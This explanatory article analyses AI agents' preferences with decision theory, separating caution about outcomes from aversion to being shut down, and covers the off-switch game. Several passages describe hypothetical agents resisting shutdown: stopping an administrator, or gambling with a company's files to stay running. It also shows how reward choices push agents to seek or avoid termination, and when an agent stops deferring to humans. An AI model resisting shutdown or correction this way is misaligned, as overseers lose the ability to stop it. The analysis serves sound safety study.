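# Risk aversion over outcomes and aversion to being shut down in AI agents

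## What is the difference between being cautious about outcomes and not wanting to be shut down?

An AI agent is a computer system that chooses actions, such as editing files, booking travel or steering a robot, in pursuit of a goal. Researchers often describe its preferences using decision theory, the study of choice when the results of an action are uncertain. Two of those preferences affect whether people can keep an agent under control. Outcome risk aversion is a preference for a surer result in the world over a gamble with the same or a somewhat higher average. Termination aversion is a preference against being shut down, apart from any effect the shutdown has on the world. An agent can have either one without the other, but they are easy to confuse from the outside.

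Suppose an employee asks an office agent to tidy up the company's shared drive. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, gives an example of how this can go wrong, in which a user asks for a desktop clean-up and the assistant deletes all the files. The office agent has a bulk-deletion tool but declines to use it, and instead sends the employee a list of files to check. It may have declined because somebody could lose the only copy of a contract, or because the IT department switches off agents that destroy contracts and the agent counts its own shutdown as a loss. The log would show the same actions in either case.

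Now suppose that the agent has misread the instruction and is already deleting the files, and that the quickest way to stop the deletion is for an administrator to shut the agent down. Shutdown is now the safe option for the files. An agent that held back for the sake of the contract accepts the shutdown and may even ask for it, whereas one that held back to stay switched on has a reason to stop the administrator.

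The same choice can come from different motives in cases other than shutdown too. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) describes an AI assistant that watches Alice choose vegetables over ice cream. If Alice enjoys vegetables, the assistant should cook them more often. If she dislikes them and eats them for her health, it should look for a healthier ice cream. Her choice is consistent with both motives. To tell them apart, the assistant needs to see a choice in which enjoyment and health would lead her to different options. The running deletion is a choice of this kind for the office agent.

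### Risk aversion in small numbers

Expected utility theory, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lays it out, has three components. A utility function u gives each outcome a number, a probability function says how likely each outcome is, and a rule combines them. The rule is to multiply each outcome's utility by its probability and add up:

EU = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

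The agent picks the option with the highest total.

Suppose an agent can choose between $40 for sure and a coin flip that pays $100 or nothing, which averages $50. If its utility equals the number of dollars, the flip has an expected utility of 50 and the sure $40 has a utility of 40, so the agent takes the flip. This agent is risk-neutral. If its utility is the square root of the dollars, the flip has an expected utility of 5 (half of 10) and the sure $40 has a utility of about 6.3, so the agent takes the $40. The square-root curve is concave, meaning it flattens as it rises, so getting $50 less than the flip's average lowers utility more than getting $50 above it raises utility.

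We can measure this caution with the certainty equivalent, the guaranteed amount that an agent values as much as a given gamble. The flip's certainty equivalent is $50 for the risk-neutral agent. It is $25 for the square-root agent, because the flip's expected utility for that agent is 5, which is the square root of 25. The square-root agent would therefore give up as much as half the average payoff to avoid the risk.

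Its caution depends on how rich it is, however. Give the square-root agent $1,000 beforehand and it values the same flip at about $49.40, which is nearly risk-neutral. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), a research organisation's proposal for training AI systems to be cautious about resources such as money and computing power, recommends a utility function that lacks this feature. Its name is constant absolute risk aversion, or CARA, and its form is

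u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw)

where w is the agent's wealth and α sets how fast the curve flattens. With α = 0.01 and wealth in dollars, the sure $40 scores about 0.330 and the coin flip about 0.316. The agent takes the $40, though not by much: the flip's certainty equivalent is about $38. It stays at $38 however much the agent already owns. Extra wealth multiplies the exponential term of every outcome by the same factor, and so leaves the ranking of the options unchanged.

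CARA utility also never rises above 1, however much money the agent has. With α = 0.01, an agent prefers a 51% chance of $394 to a 50% chance of owning the universe. Forethought grants that this may look silly but still wants agents to have such preferences, because they would then choose a modest, probable wage over a chance to seize power. A theorem of Matthew Rabin's, reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains the odd preference. It shows that an expected-utility maximiser that rejects an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110, whatever its wealth, must also reject an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any sum. The theorem applies to any CARA agent that refuses the smaller bet once, because that agent would refuse it at every level of wealth. A much smaller α softens the effect. At one millionth, the agent is close to risk-neutral about gambles of around $1,000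 and still very cautious about gambles of many millions.

Two agents can make the same cautious choice about outcomes for different reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two coffee drinkers who both prefer one cup for certain to a coin flip between none and two. One cannot tolerate a second cup. The other would enjoy it as much as the first, but would give up a guaranteed minimum only for the chance of a very large gain. Expected utility theory has to represent both with the same utility curve, which flattens as cups are added. The philosopher Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility theory can keep the second drinker's curve straight and explain the caution by giving more weight to the worse result. Both drinkers count as risk averse over outcomes here, because they care about coffee and how it is spread over the possible results.

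Uncertainty aversion, also called ambiguity aversion, is a separate preference for options with known probabilities over options with unknown ones. The standard illustration is Daniel Ellsberg's urn, in which one third of the balls are red and the rest are black or yellow in an unknown mix. Given a bet that pays $100 if they pick the right color, many people would rather bet on red than on black. Many of the same people would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single set of probabilities supports both preferences, because the first implies that black is less likely than red and the second implies that it is more likely. The curve of the utility function cannot explain the pattern either, since every bet pays $100 or nothing.

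Judging each bet by the lowest expected utility that the evidence allows does explain it. On a scale where $100 counts as 1, red scores 1/3 and black scores 0, while "black or yellow" scores 2/3 and "red or yellow" scores 1/3. The office agent would show risk aversion if it were reluctant to use a deletion tool that fails one time in twenty, and uncertainty aversion if it were reluctant to use a tool whose failure rate nobody has measured.

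None of these calculations includes the agent's own existence as a factor, and shutdown does not always come out as the better option. If a household robot's arms go limp when the power fails, it may have good reason to want its power left on while it is carrying a pan of hot oil. That reason concerns the safety of the people in the kitchen, so it no longer applies once the robot has put the pan down.

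### Ends and means in avoiding shutdown

An agent has termination aversion if its utility falls when it is shut down, even though everything else stays the same. The size of the fall is the termination penalty, D. An agent with a D of 10 accepts shutdown only when it brings at least 10 units of good elsewhere.

An agent's self-preservation is instrumental if it avoids shutdown only because it cannot pursue its goal once switched off. If the work is done, or an equally good replacement will finish it, the agent has no reason to stay on.

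Only an agent with termination aversion values its own existence as an end in itself. This distinction settles a once-confused dispute about whether an AI system would resist being switched off. Some commentators held that it would have no reason to unless somebody programmed it to preserve itself. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that self-preservation would arise as a subgoal of many other goals. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) agree with him in *The Off-Switch Game*, arguing that a robot indifferent between life and death must still avoid death if death would keep it from its goal. An agent can therefore have a reason to resist shutdown even if nobody programmed it to preserve itself and D is exactly zero.

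A goal-directed agent need not resist shutdown. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) discusses a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley about an agent that can influence whether someone presses its shutdown button. Given six assumptions about how the agent forms preferences and plans, it will reliably prevent the button from being pressed if it prefers what it expects to happen without shutdown. If it prefers what it expects to happen after shutdown, it will press the button itself. An agent can therefore have an instrumental motive to avoid shutdown or to seek it, depending on what it wants and who carries on after it stops. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds that a system that prefers to continue can resist only if it has actions available that could affect the interruption.

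An agent can also value shutdown for its own sake. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026) discusses giving an AI system the primary goal of being turned off, which amounts to a negative D. Having this goal is also separate from caring about what happens in the world. It would not make the agent any safer with people's files, and the paper raises the worry that the agent might first launch other powerful systems to ensure its own shutdown.

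*Detecting Intrinsic and Instrumental Self-Preservation in Autonomous Agents* (Altman, 2026) notes that an agent that pursues continued operation as an end can behave in much the same way as one that pursues it as a means, which makes the two difficult to tell apart by watching them. The paper proposes looking at statistical patterns in the agents' internal states instead, and reports perfect detection. The test agents operated in gridworlds, which are simple simulated environments, and their true objectives were known beforehand, so the result is so far only weak evidence that the method would work on large language models.

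In *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation*, Chin (2026) attributes the self-preserving behaviour of present-day agents in adversarial tests to goal pursuit combined with tools and awareness of the situation, and rules out a survival instinct. This is plausible, but *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews such experiments and finds that they cannot yet separate instrumental self-preservation from simpler behaviour that the test scenarios trigger. The experiments can therefore hardly rule out that agents value survival for its own sake.

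Training can also make an agent value for its own sake something that was only useful as a means. Marklund and colleagues show that a common way of learning a reward function from human choices can assign reward to states that people value only for what comes later. In their three-state example, the agent stays in the intermediate state forever and never collects the reward that made that state worth visiting. An agent has to be switched on before it can do nearly anything useful. If reward learning mistakenly assigned reward to being switched on in the same way, instrumental self-preservation would become termination aversion. This is an extrapolation from a toy model, and how often it happens in real training is an open question.

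### Why people run the two together

For an animal, avoiding bad outcomes and staying alive are nearly the same thing, because death is usually among the worst things that can happen to it and the serious dangers it meets are mostly dangers to itself. The same is true of people most of the time. A climber who turns back below the summit avoids both a bad outcome and death. But a firefighter who enters a burning house risks death to prevent a bad outcome for somebody else. For a software agent, the bad outcome ordinarily threatens somebody else too. A lost contract, for example, harms the company, and shutting the agent down may prevent that harm.

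Ordinary language does not help distinguish caution about outcomes from not wanting to be shut down, because saying that an agent "was careful" or "played safe" leaves out what it was careful of and whose safety it was protecting. Omohundro's phrase "basic AI drives" also suggests something biological, though *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that it refers to proposed tendencies in behaviour, not instincts.

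The difference can also be hard to see in the mathematics. In the off-switch game, a robot may act, switch itself off, or propose its action and let a human decide. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assign the outcome "off" a utility of zero "without loss of generality". As a choice of scale this is harmless, because adding the same constant to the utility of every outcome changes no decision. But the robot in the game has no utility apart from the human's, so the model also sets D to zero, and a reader who takes the zero as only a convention will miss that assumption.

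In other settings, the choice of zero point for rewards changes what the agent does. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) studies idealised agents that maximise total future reward. Death ends all further rewards, so it has an implicit reward of zero. Suppose an agent expects three more rewards of 0.6 if it stays on. Ignoring any discount for delay, life is worth 1.8 and death 0, so the agent avoids death. If the designer subtracts 1 from every reward, each becomes −0.4 and life is worth −1.2. Death is still worth 0, so the agent now seeks it. The agent's behaviour reverses because the designer shifted the rewards for living, without adding or removing a fear of death. Martin and colleagues prove more generally that their agent avoids certain death when rewards are never negative and seeks it when they are always negative.

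### Four agents and one job

In the shared drive example, suppose a newer system is now available to take over. The agent must decide which of them does the tidying, and whether to use the bulk tool or go file by file. If the agent does the job itself, the bulk tool is equally likely to be worth $100 or nothing to the company, while going file by file is worth a sure $40. The newer system does slightly better with either method: the bulk tool is equally likely to be worth $110 or nothing, and going file by file is worth a sure $45. If the agent hands over the job, the company shuts it down. The newer system will finish the work, so the old agent has no instrumental reason to keep itself running.

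Suppose the risk-neutral agents' utility equals the dollars they receive, and the risk-averse agents' utility follows the CARA curve with α = 0.01. For agents with termination aversion, shutdown lowers utility by 10 if they are risk-neutral and by 0.1 if they are risk-averse. Each agent then makes a different choice.

| | Without termination aversion | With termination aversion |
|---|---|---|
| **Risk-neutral** | Hands over and has the newer system use the bulk tool (average $55) | Stays on and uses the bulk tool itself (average $50) |
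| **Risk-averse** | Hands over and has the newer system go file by file (sure $45) | Stays on and goes file by file itself (sure $40) |

The agent in the bottom right cell looks cautious, and its choice costs the company $5. Now suppose it has no time to go file by file, so it can only get a sure result by handing over and being shut down. Handing over for the sure $45 scores 0.362 on the CARA curve, and subtracting the penalty of 0.1 leaves 0.262. Running the bulk tool itself scores 0.316. The agent therefore stays on and gambles with the company's files, although its attitude to risk has not changed. With the same curve and no penalty, it would have handed over.

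## Where does each attitude sit in an agent's utility function?

The agent that gambled with the company's files weighed two things together: how much money the company would have, and whether the agent itself would still be running. Let w be the money the agent cares about, whoever owns it. Its utility is then

u(w) while the agent is running

u(w) − D once it is off

Outcome risk aversion is the curvature of u, meaning how quickly the curve flattens as w grows. Termination aversion is the drop D from the first line to the second. A graph of the agent's utility against money shows two copies of the same curve, with the "off" copy D units below the "on" copy. The agent treats gambles differently if both copies bend more or less, and it treats shutdown differently if the "off" copy moves up or down.

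Only the gap between the copies matters, and its size depends on the utility scale. If we multiply every utility by 100, D also becomes 100 times larger, and the agent behaves as before. This is why the risk-neutral agents in the shared drive example could have a penalty of 10 and the CARA agents a penalty of 0.1. The first penalty is measured in dollars, and the second is on a scale that has an upper limit of 1.

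### Two choices that tell them apart

A gamble can reveal the curvature if the agent's choice has no effect on shutdown. The tester offers the agent $40 for sure or a coin flip between $100 and nothing. The risk-neutral agent takes the flip and the CARA agent with α = 0.01 takes the $40 (0.330 against 0.316), whatever D is. The penalty lowers both options' scores by the same amount, which is zero if the agent will stay on, D if it will be shut down, and 0.2D if it has a 20% chance of being shut down.

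A shutdown test can reveal the penalty. Here the agent gets $40 either way and chooses only whether to be on or off afterwards. An agent with a D of zero is indifferent, however curved its utility. An agent with a positive D prefers to stay on, and the tester can ask how much of the $40 it would give up to do so. The most it will pay is the x that solves

u(40 − x) = u(40) − D

A risk-neutral agent with a D of 10 will pay up to $10. A CARA agent with a D of 0.05 will pay up to about $7.20, because that lowers its utility by 0.05, from 0.330 (the utility of $40) to 0.280 (the utility of about $32.80).

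The results mean little if the tests mix the two attitudes. Suppose losing the coin flip also led to shutdown. A risk-neutral agent with a D of 30 would then value the flip at 50 − 15 = 35 and take the sure $40, and the tester would mistake its termination aversion for caution about money. In the shutdown test, an agent with a D of zero may still pay to stay on for instrumental reasons if it has work left that nobody else will do equally well.

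The price in the shutdown test shows whether D is positive, but its size also depends on the curve. For a CARA agent with w dollars either way, the formula is

x = (1/α) ln(1 + De^(αw))

With a D of 0.05, the CARA agent pays about $7 to stay on when it has $40, about $44 when it has $240 and about $213 when it has $500. Each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before, so a richer agent can give up more dollars before it loses 0.05 in utility. The risk-neutral agent with a D of 10 pays $10 at any level of wealth. The CARA agent's attitude to money gambles stays constant as its wealth grows, but the amount it pays to stay on rises. A tester who saw that amount rise from $7 to $213 might conclude that the agent had become more attached to running, although D had not changed.

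### A penalty nobody wrote down

Many agents have no D in their design. In reinforcement learning, the designer gives the agent a reward at each step and the agent learns to maximise the total. Suppose an agent has ten steps left, earns 0.5 for each step it runs, and earns nothing after shutdown. If the designer subtracts 1 from the reward for each running step, the value of staying on falls from 5 to −5 and the agent prefers shutdown, as in the earlier example with three rewards. If the designer also subtracts 1 for each of the ten steps it would spend off, shutdown is worth −10 and the agent again prefers to stay on, by the original margin of 5.

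A constant bonus for each running step therefore acts as a termination penalty equal to the bonus times the number of steps left. Subtracting 1 from each step's reward with ten steps left lowered D by 10. This did not change the agent's attitude to risk. If two gambles over rewards leave the agent running for the same number of steps, the constant adds the same amount to both, and the agent ranks them as before. Designers may come to treat constants as harmless for this reason, but a constant can change the agent's choices when its actions affect how long it runs.

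The theory of reward shaping, the practice of adding extra rewards to speed up learning, makes the condition precise. Andrew Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 which additions leave the best policy unchanged, and *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) restates their theorem. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Here γ is the discount factor, a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Over a whole run, the terms cancel except for one from the first state, which is the same for every policy, and one from the last. In tasks that can end, the term from the last state must also not depend on what the agent does, so designers usually set the potential to zero wherever a run ends.

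A constant bonus breaks that rule. With γ = 0.9, a bonus of 1 per step has the required form if every state has a potential of −10, because 0.9 × (−10) + 10 = 1. But the states where a run ends then also have a potential of −10, when it should be zero. The final term is −9 for a run that ends after one step and about −3.5 for one that ends after ten, so the agent gains by ending later, whatever the task.

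This can happen unintentionally. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026), which examines reward functions that language models write for other agents, warns that per-step bonuses can favour longer runs or delayed termination. A one-time bonus for reaching a milestone doesn't accumulate, but it can still change which path the agent prefers.

The effect appears in working software for imitation learning, in which an agent infers a reward from demonstrations. *DERAIL* (2020), a set of diagnostic tasks for such algorithms, reports that many implementations wrongly give the end of a run a value of zero. Two of its tasks test for this mistake. In both, the agent can move back and forth between two states until time runs out, or enter a third state that ends the run. Every reward is +1 in EarlyTerm+, so the agent should keep going, and −1 in EarlyTerm−, so it should quit. An algorithm with a built-in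 tendency to quit does well on EarlyTerm− without having learned anything about the task, but does badly on EarlyTerm+.

The bias can come from the formula that turns demonstrations into rewards. Generative adversarial imitation learning trains a network to tell the agent's behaviour from an expert's, and rewards the agent for passing as the expert. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) explains that a version whose rewards are always positive gives the agent a "survival bias", which makes that version unsuitable for tasks the agent should finish. A version whose rewards are always negative gives the agent a "termination bias", so it ends the run as soon as it can. In the paper's experiments, the negative version failed to learn the task when a run could end in several ways.

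Kostrikov and colleagues had already proposed a remedy in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018). They treat the end of a run as an absorbing state, which the agent enters and never leaves, and learn its reward from the demonstrations as for any other state. An extra input marks when the agent is in that state, so the network can learn whether the expert would want to be there. The value of the last action then includes all the later rewards from the absorbing state. A simple formula gives this infinite sum, but they found using it much less stable in practice.

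In these simulations, ending the run is part of the task, and no administrator tries to stop the agent. But they show that a default value of zero gives ordinary learning algorithms a preference for or against stopping.

### Death as missing probability

Martin and colleagues found the zero in a more abstract setting: AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent that can learn any computable environment. AIXI weighs every program that might be producing what it perceives. Some of those programs stop producing output, and no algorithm can identify them all in advance, so AIXI has to include them. Its probabilities for what it will perceive next can therefore add up to less than 1.

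Suppose a model of the agent's environment assigns a probability of 0.6 to one perception and 0.3 to another, and no other perception is possible. Martin and colleagues interpret the missing 0.1 as the agent's probability of dying, because an agent that perceives nothing further can take no further action.

One could also model death as an absorbing state with a fixed reward at every later step. Martin and colleagues prove (Theorem 5) that if this reward is 0, every policy has the same value in both models. A policy's value is a sum of rewards weighted by their probabilities, so leaving a future out of the sum has the same effect as giving it a reward of 0 at every step. The agent therefore behaves as if death had a reward of 0, although that number appears nowhere in its design.

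Their results about avoiding and seeking death concern an agent that knows the true environment and has at least one action whose value is not zero. If rewards are never negative, that action must be worth more than zero, so the agent prefers it to certain death, which is worth zero (Theorem 7). If rewards are always negative, every way of staying alive is worth less than zero, so the agent takes a fatal action whenever it has one (Theorem 8). Death is therefore as bad as the worst possible life when rewards lie between 0 and 1, and as good as the best possible life when they lie between −1 and 0.

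Both theorems concern certain, immediate death. An agent with positive rewards may still accept some chance of death for a high enough reward. The reversal disappears if the designer models death as an explicit state and shifts that state's reward along with the others, as in the ten-step example.

Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest using the reversal for safety, by giving an agent negative rewards so that it would destroy itself once it was competent enough. They acknowledge that a suicidal agent would also be dangerous, and that it would be hard to give it a relatively safe way to end itself.

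An agent can also take deadly risks because of its beliefs, rather than the curvature of its utility or its D. AIXI learns about its environment from experience, but it never observes its own death. Each time it survives a dangerous step, it becomes more confident that the danger does not exist. Martin and colleagues show that its estimated probability of death, on the path it actually follows, tends to zero whatever the true danger. It may still believe that jumping off a cliff would kill it, provided it has never jumped. Someone who watched this agent take risks might conclude that it was indifferent to death, when it had underestimated the chance of dying.

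Nobody can build AIXI because it is not computable, and Martin and colleagues warn that real agents may behave differently. But the same default causes the same two biases in imitation learning, which makes the zero-reward problem seem less unusual.

### Termination or ignorance?

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, point out that missing probability need not mean death. It may mean only that some of the agent's models have stopped making predictions. The agent then faces a set of probability distributions, each of which spreads the missing probability differently over the ways its experience might continue. Wyeth and Hutter use the Choquet integral to evaluate a policy by its lowest expected utility across that set. The same worst-case rule accounted for the choices people make with Ellsberg's urn, so an agent that uses it is averse to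 uncertainty.

The two readings can lead to opposite choices. In one of Wyeth and Hutter's examples, a safe action pays 1 at every step. A risky action pays 2, but each time the agent takes it there is an even chance that the environment stops before paying. Rewards at the first step count for half, rewards at the second for a quarter, and so on. Always taking the safe action is worth 1. If the agent reads the stop as death, always taking the risky action is worth

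2 × (1/2 × 1/2 + 1/4 × 1/4 + …) = 2/3

so it plays safe.

Suppose the agent interprets the stop as ignorance. The lowest reward in this environment is 1, so the worst continuation the agent can imagine gives a reward of 1 at every step forever. Always taking the risky action guarantees at least that, for a total value of 1, plus an extra reward of 1 at each step where the environment is still running, which adds 1/3. The value on this reading is therefore 4/3, though Wyeth and Hutter say only that it is above 2/3. The agent takes the risky action and, if the stop really is death, has an even chance of dying at the first step.

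Subtracting 1 from every reward makes the agent that reads the stop as death switch to the risky action, while the agent that reads it as ignorance keeps its original choice. The safe action now gives a reward of 0 and the risky one gives 1, so on either reading, always taking the safe action is worth 0 and always taking the risky action is worth 1/3. The readings agree here because the worst possible continuation is worth 0, the same as death. Wyeth and Hutter prove that they agree whenever rewards are non-negative and include 0. A constant shift can never change how the agent that reads the stop as ignorance ranks policies, because its worst case shifts by the same amount as everything else. If all rewards were negative, that agent would value the stop as the worst possible continuation and would have no reason to seek it.

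Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that missing probability tends to match the chance of death. They also doubt that ignorance by itself justifies assuming the worst. An agent could instead scale up the remaining probabilities until they add up to 1. In the original example, it would then ignore the danger and value the risky policy at 2.

When people shut an agent down, nobody needs to guess which reading is right, because the designers know that shutdown is possible and what it does. They can represent it as a state with its own value, D. Wyeth and Hutter's framework allows this. Under the death reading, the designer must assign a utility to every history that ends, and can set that utility to D, including a D of zero.

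### What economists learned from pricing human life

Economists ran into the same problem when they tried to value human survival. For most economic questions, adding a constant to everyone's utility changes nothing. Hall and Jones (2007), in *The Value of Life and the Rise in Health Spending*, studied a question for which it matters a great deal. In their basic model, a person's lifetime utility is the number of years they expect to live multiplied by their utility per year, and death counts as zero. In the version with their preferred curvature, a year with consumption c has a utility of

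u(c) = b − 1/c

Increasing the constant b raises the value of being alive without changing the shape of the curve. Suppose a person's consumption this year is equally likely to be 1 or 2. The certainty equivalent of this gamble is about 1.33 whether b is 2 or 3. But the value of an extra year of life, in units of consumption, is bc² − c. When consumption is 1, an extra year is worth 1 unit if b is 2 and 2 units if b is 3.

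Hall and Jones set the curvature and the constant b from different evidence. They took the curvature from research on saving, asset prices and labour supply, then chose b = 26 to match a value of $3 million for the life of an American in their late thirties in 2000. When they raised that value to $4 million and then $5 million, b rose to 34.35 and 42.70 and the curvature did not change. The constant works like the per-step bonus in reinforcement learning, adding a fixed amount of utility for each year the person is alive.

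The value of a year also rises steeply with consumption. With b at 2, doubling consumption from 1 to 2 raises the value of an extra year from 1 to 6. Hall and Jones use this to explain why people spend a growing share of their income on health as they get richer. For the same reason, the CARA agent offered more to stay on as it got richer.

If b is too low, the model can imply that death is better than living. With b at 2 and consumption at 0.4, a year of life has a utility of −0.5, so a longer life lowers the total. In *Beyond Expected Utility in the Economics of Health and Longevity*, Córdoba and Ripoll (2013) report that standard utility functions, fitted to data from different countries, imply that life is "a bad rather than a good" for a sizable fraction of the world's population. They treat this as a limitation of the framework, and in *Risk Aversion and the Value of Life* (2017) they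 propose more flexible preferences that avoid such implausible values. The problem is the economic counterpart of Martin and colleagues' Theorem 8, since in both cases a badly placed zero makes death better than living.

The separation between curvature and level is less tidy when we compare different agents. Eeckhoudt and Hammitt (2001), in *Risk Aversion and the Value of Mortality Risk*, start from a more general model with one utility curve for a person who survives and another for a person who dies, which may have different shapes. The amount the person would pay for a small reduction in the risk of death, per unit of risk, is

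(utility if alive − utility if dead) / (expected utility of an extra dollar)

As expected, curvature does not appear in this formula, because risk aversion is a dislike of spreading outcomes further apart, and a gamble between life and death has fixed end points. In the u(w) − D model, the formula reduces to D divided by the slope of u. The CARA agent with $40 and a D of 0.05 would pay about 7.5 cents to remove one percentage point of shutdown risk.

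Curvature still matters indirectly, because making a utility curve bend more usually changes its slope. For example, two agents might each have $100, care about money only while they are running, and assign a utility of 0 to being off. One is risk-neutral, with utility equal to its dollars, so it would pay about $1.00 to remove one percentage point of shutdown risk. The other has a CARA utility curve with α = 0.01, scaled to run from 0 at $0 to 100 at $100. Its curve is flatter at $100, so a dollar is worth less to it there and it would pay about $1.72.

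We could instead draw the CARA curve with the same height and slope as the straight line at $100. The agent would then pay $1.00, like the risk-neutral one, but it would rather be off than run with less than about $31. Both comparisons are legitimate, so there is no single answer to whether risk aversion makes an agent value survival more. Eeckhoudt and Hammitt (2004) conclude in the published version of their paper that the relationship is ambiguous under many plausible assumptions.

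The separation also depends on expected utility theory. Eeckhoudt and Hammitt consider Menahem Yaari's alternative, in which utility is linear and a cautious person gives extra weight to the probability of the worse result. Someone who treats a 10% chance of death as though it were 20% will pay twice as much to remove it. Buchak's theory explains caution in a similar way. An agent with this kind of caution would also give extra weight to shutdown risk, even with the same D. The gamble test would then cleanly separate the two attitudes only if shutdown were certain or impossible, because any other chance of shutdown might no longer affect both options equally.

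The curvature and level of utility also interact in long-term plans. Bommier, Harenberg and colleagues (2020) model saving over a lifetime in *Recursive Preferences, the Value of Life, and Household Finance* and find that greater risk aversion leads people to save less when life has a positive value. They spend more while young and leave money to their heirs if they die, so they lose less from an early death. Studies that reached a different result had implicitly given life a negative value. The level of utility can thus determine the direction in which risk aversion changes a decision.

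Curvature matters most when great wealth comes with a risk of death. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Charles Jones asks how much extinction risk would be worth taking for the economic gains that AI might bring. With logarithmic utility, which rises without limit as consumption grows, a one-in-three chance of extinction can be worth taking in his models. With a risk aversion of 2 or more, utility has a ceiling and the acceptable risk is much lower.

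The CARA agent's utility also has a ceiling. At $500, its utility is about 0.993, so no amount of money can add more than 0.007. If its D is 0.05, it will refuse any offer with more than about a 13% chance of shutdown. A risk-neutral agent with a D of 10 would accept certain shutdown for anything over $10.

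## Why does uncertainty about human wishes make an agent accept shutdown?

An agent that works on someone's behalf but is unsure what that person wants can have a reason to accept shutdown even if it gets nothing in return. The person's decision to stop it is evidence that it was about to do something unwelcome. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues designed the off-switch game to make this argument precise.

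The game has two players, a robot and a human. The robot has one action in mind, such as booking a hotel room, and the action is worth U to the human. She knows U but cannot fully explain her preferences to the robot, which has only a probability distribution over the values that U might take. The robot's goal is to make her utility as high as possible. It moves first and has three options:

- It can act without giving her a chance to stop it, for instance by disabling its off switch. The result is worth U.
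- It can switch itself off, so that the action never happens. The result is worth 0.
- It can defer, which means proposing the action and waiting. She then either lets the robot go ahead, for U, or switches it off, for 0.

The 0 is the value to the human of a world without the action. If the human will have to sleep in a railway station unless the robot books her a room, the night in the station has value 0, and U is the difference the room makes. The robot's penalty for being terminated, D, is a separate quantity and is zero throughout the game.

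### The theorem and its proof

A rational human, in this game, allows the action whenever U is zero or more and stops it whenever U is negative. Deferring to her therefore yields either U or 0, whichever is larger. If E stands for the average over the robot's beliefs, the three options are worth

act: E[U]

switch off: 0

defer: E[max(U, 0)]

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring is always at least as good as the better of the other two. Whatever U turns out to be, max(U, 0) is at least as large as U and at least as large as 0. Averaging preserves that order, so

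E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

If the robot thinks that U could be positive or negative, deferring to the human is strictly better than acting or switching itself off. It beats acting because the human switches the robot off whenever U is negative, which gives 0 instead. It beats switching off because she lets the robot act whenever U is positive.

Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, uses an example from Stuart Russell, one of the game's inventors. Rob, an AI assistant, is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob considers every value of U between −40 and 60 equally likely, so booking without asking is worth 10 on average. If Rob asks first, there is a 60% chance that Alice approves, and the bookings she approves are worth 30 on average, so deferring is worth 0.6 × 30 = 18. Deferring is worth 8 more because Alice prevents every mistaken booking, and these make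 up 40% of cases and are worth −20 on average.

Now suppose Rob is 90% sure Alice wants the hotel, with U anywhere between −10 and 90. Booking is worth 40 and deferring is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5. Rob still defers, because the proof holds however confident the robot is. But the gain from deferring has fallen from 8 to 0.5, because Alice has only a 10% chance of preventing a loss, and that loss would average only 5. If Rob were certain that U was at least zero, there would be no gain, and Rob would be indifferent between deferring and booking.

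Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find the same pattern when the robot's beliefs follow a bell curve. The incentive to defer grows as the curve gets wider and shrinks as its average moves away from zero in either direction.

### What the human's answer is worth

The off-switch theorem resembles a result about information that I. J. Good published in 1967. Good compared choosing now with choosing after learning some fact. In both cases, the agent picks the option with the highest expected utility on its beliefs at the time. An agent that learns first could always ignore the fact and make the choice it would have made before, so learning first cannot lower its expected utility. Learning raises expected utility only if something the agent might learn would change its choice.

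Alice's answer is information of this kind. If she says "no", Rob learns that U is negative and doesn't make the booking it would otherwise have made. The more confident Rob is that U is positive, the less often it expects to hear "no" and the smaller the loss it expects a "no" to prevent, so it expects to gain less by asking.

Rob accepts shutdown from Alice because Rob is uncertain about U and her decision depends on U. Uncertainty alone would not be enough. An agent that cannot learn anything more about U loses nothing by replacing its whole distribution with the average. With the first set of beliefs that average is 10, so Rob would book. Rob would also book rather than let a coin toss decide whether the booking went ahead, because deferring to the coin would be worth half of 10, or 5. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues make the same point about lightning, which might switch off a robot but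 gives it no information about what anyone wants.

Good's theorem assumes that the information is free and that acquiring it does not change the agent's options or what it values. It also assumes that the agent maximises expected utility and is certain that it will revise its probabilities by conditionalisation, the standard rule for updating on evidence. Neth doubts that real agents will meet the last assumption. Exact conditionalisation can take an impractical amount of computing, so an agent would probably have to approximate it. An agent that gives some probability to updating wrongly can have good reason to refuse free information, as can some agents that are especially sensitive to risk or ambiguity.

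### When the human makes mistakes

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that a robot's deference to a human depends on the human's judgement as well as the robot's uncertainty. For example, an autonomous car driving a toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch, because the car has a good idea of what it should do and the toddler is unlikely to recognise a real emergency.

Neth puts numbers on the problem by giving Alice a human error rate, ε. If she would like the hotel, she says no with probability ε. If she would dislike it, she says yes with probability ε. The cause might be a noisy phone line, or Alice might be lying or deceiving herself about what she wants. With U between −10 and 90, deferring is now worth

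0.9 × (1 − ε) × 45 − 0.1 × ε × 5 = 40.5 − 41ε

Booking without asking is still worth 40, so Rob stops deferring once ε exceeds 0.5/41, or about 1.2%. For the less confident Rob, with U between −40 and 60, deferring is worth 18 − 26ε and booking is worth 10, so it keeps asking until Alice errs about 31% of the time.

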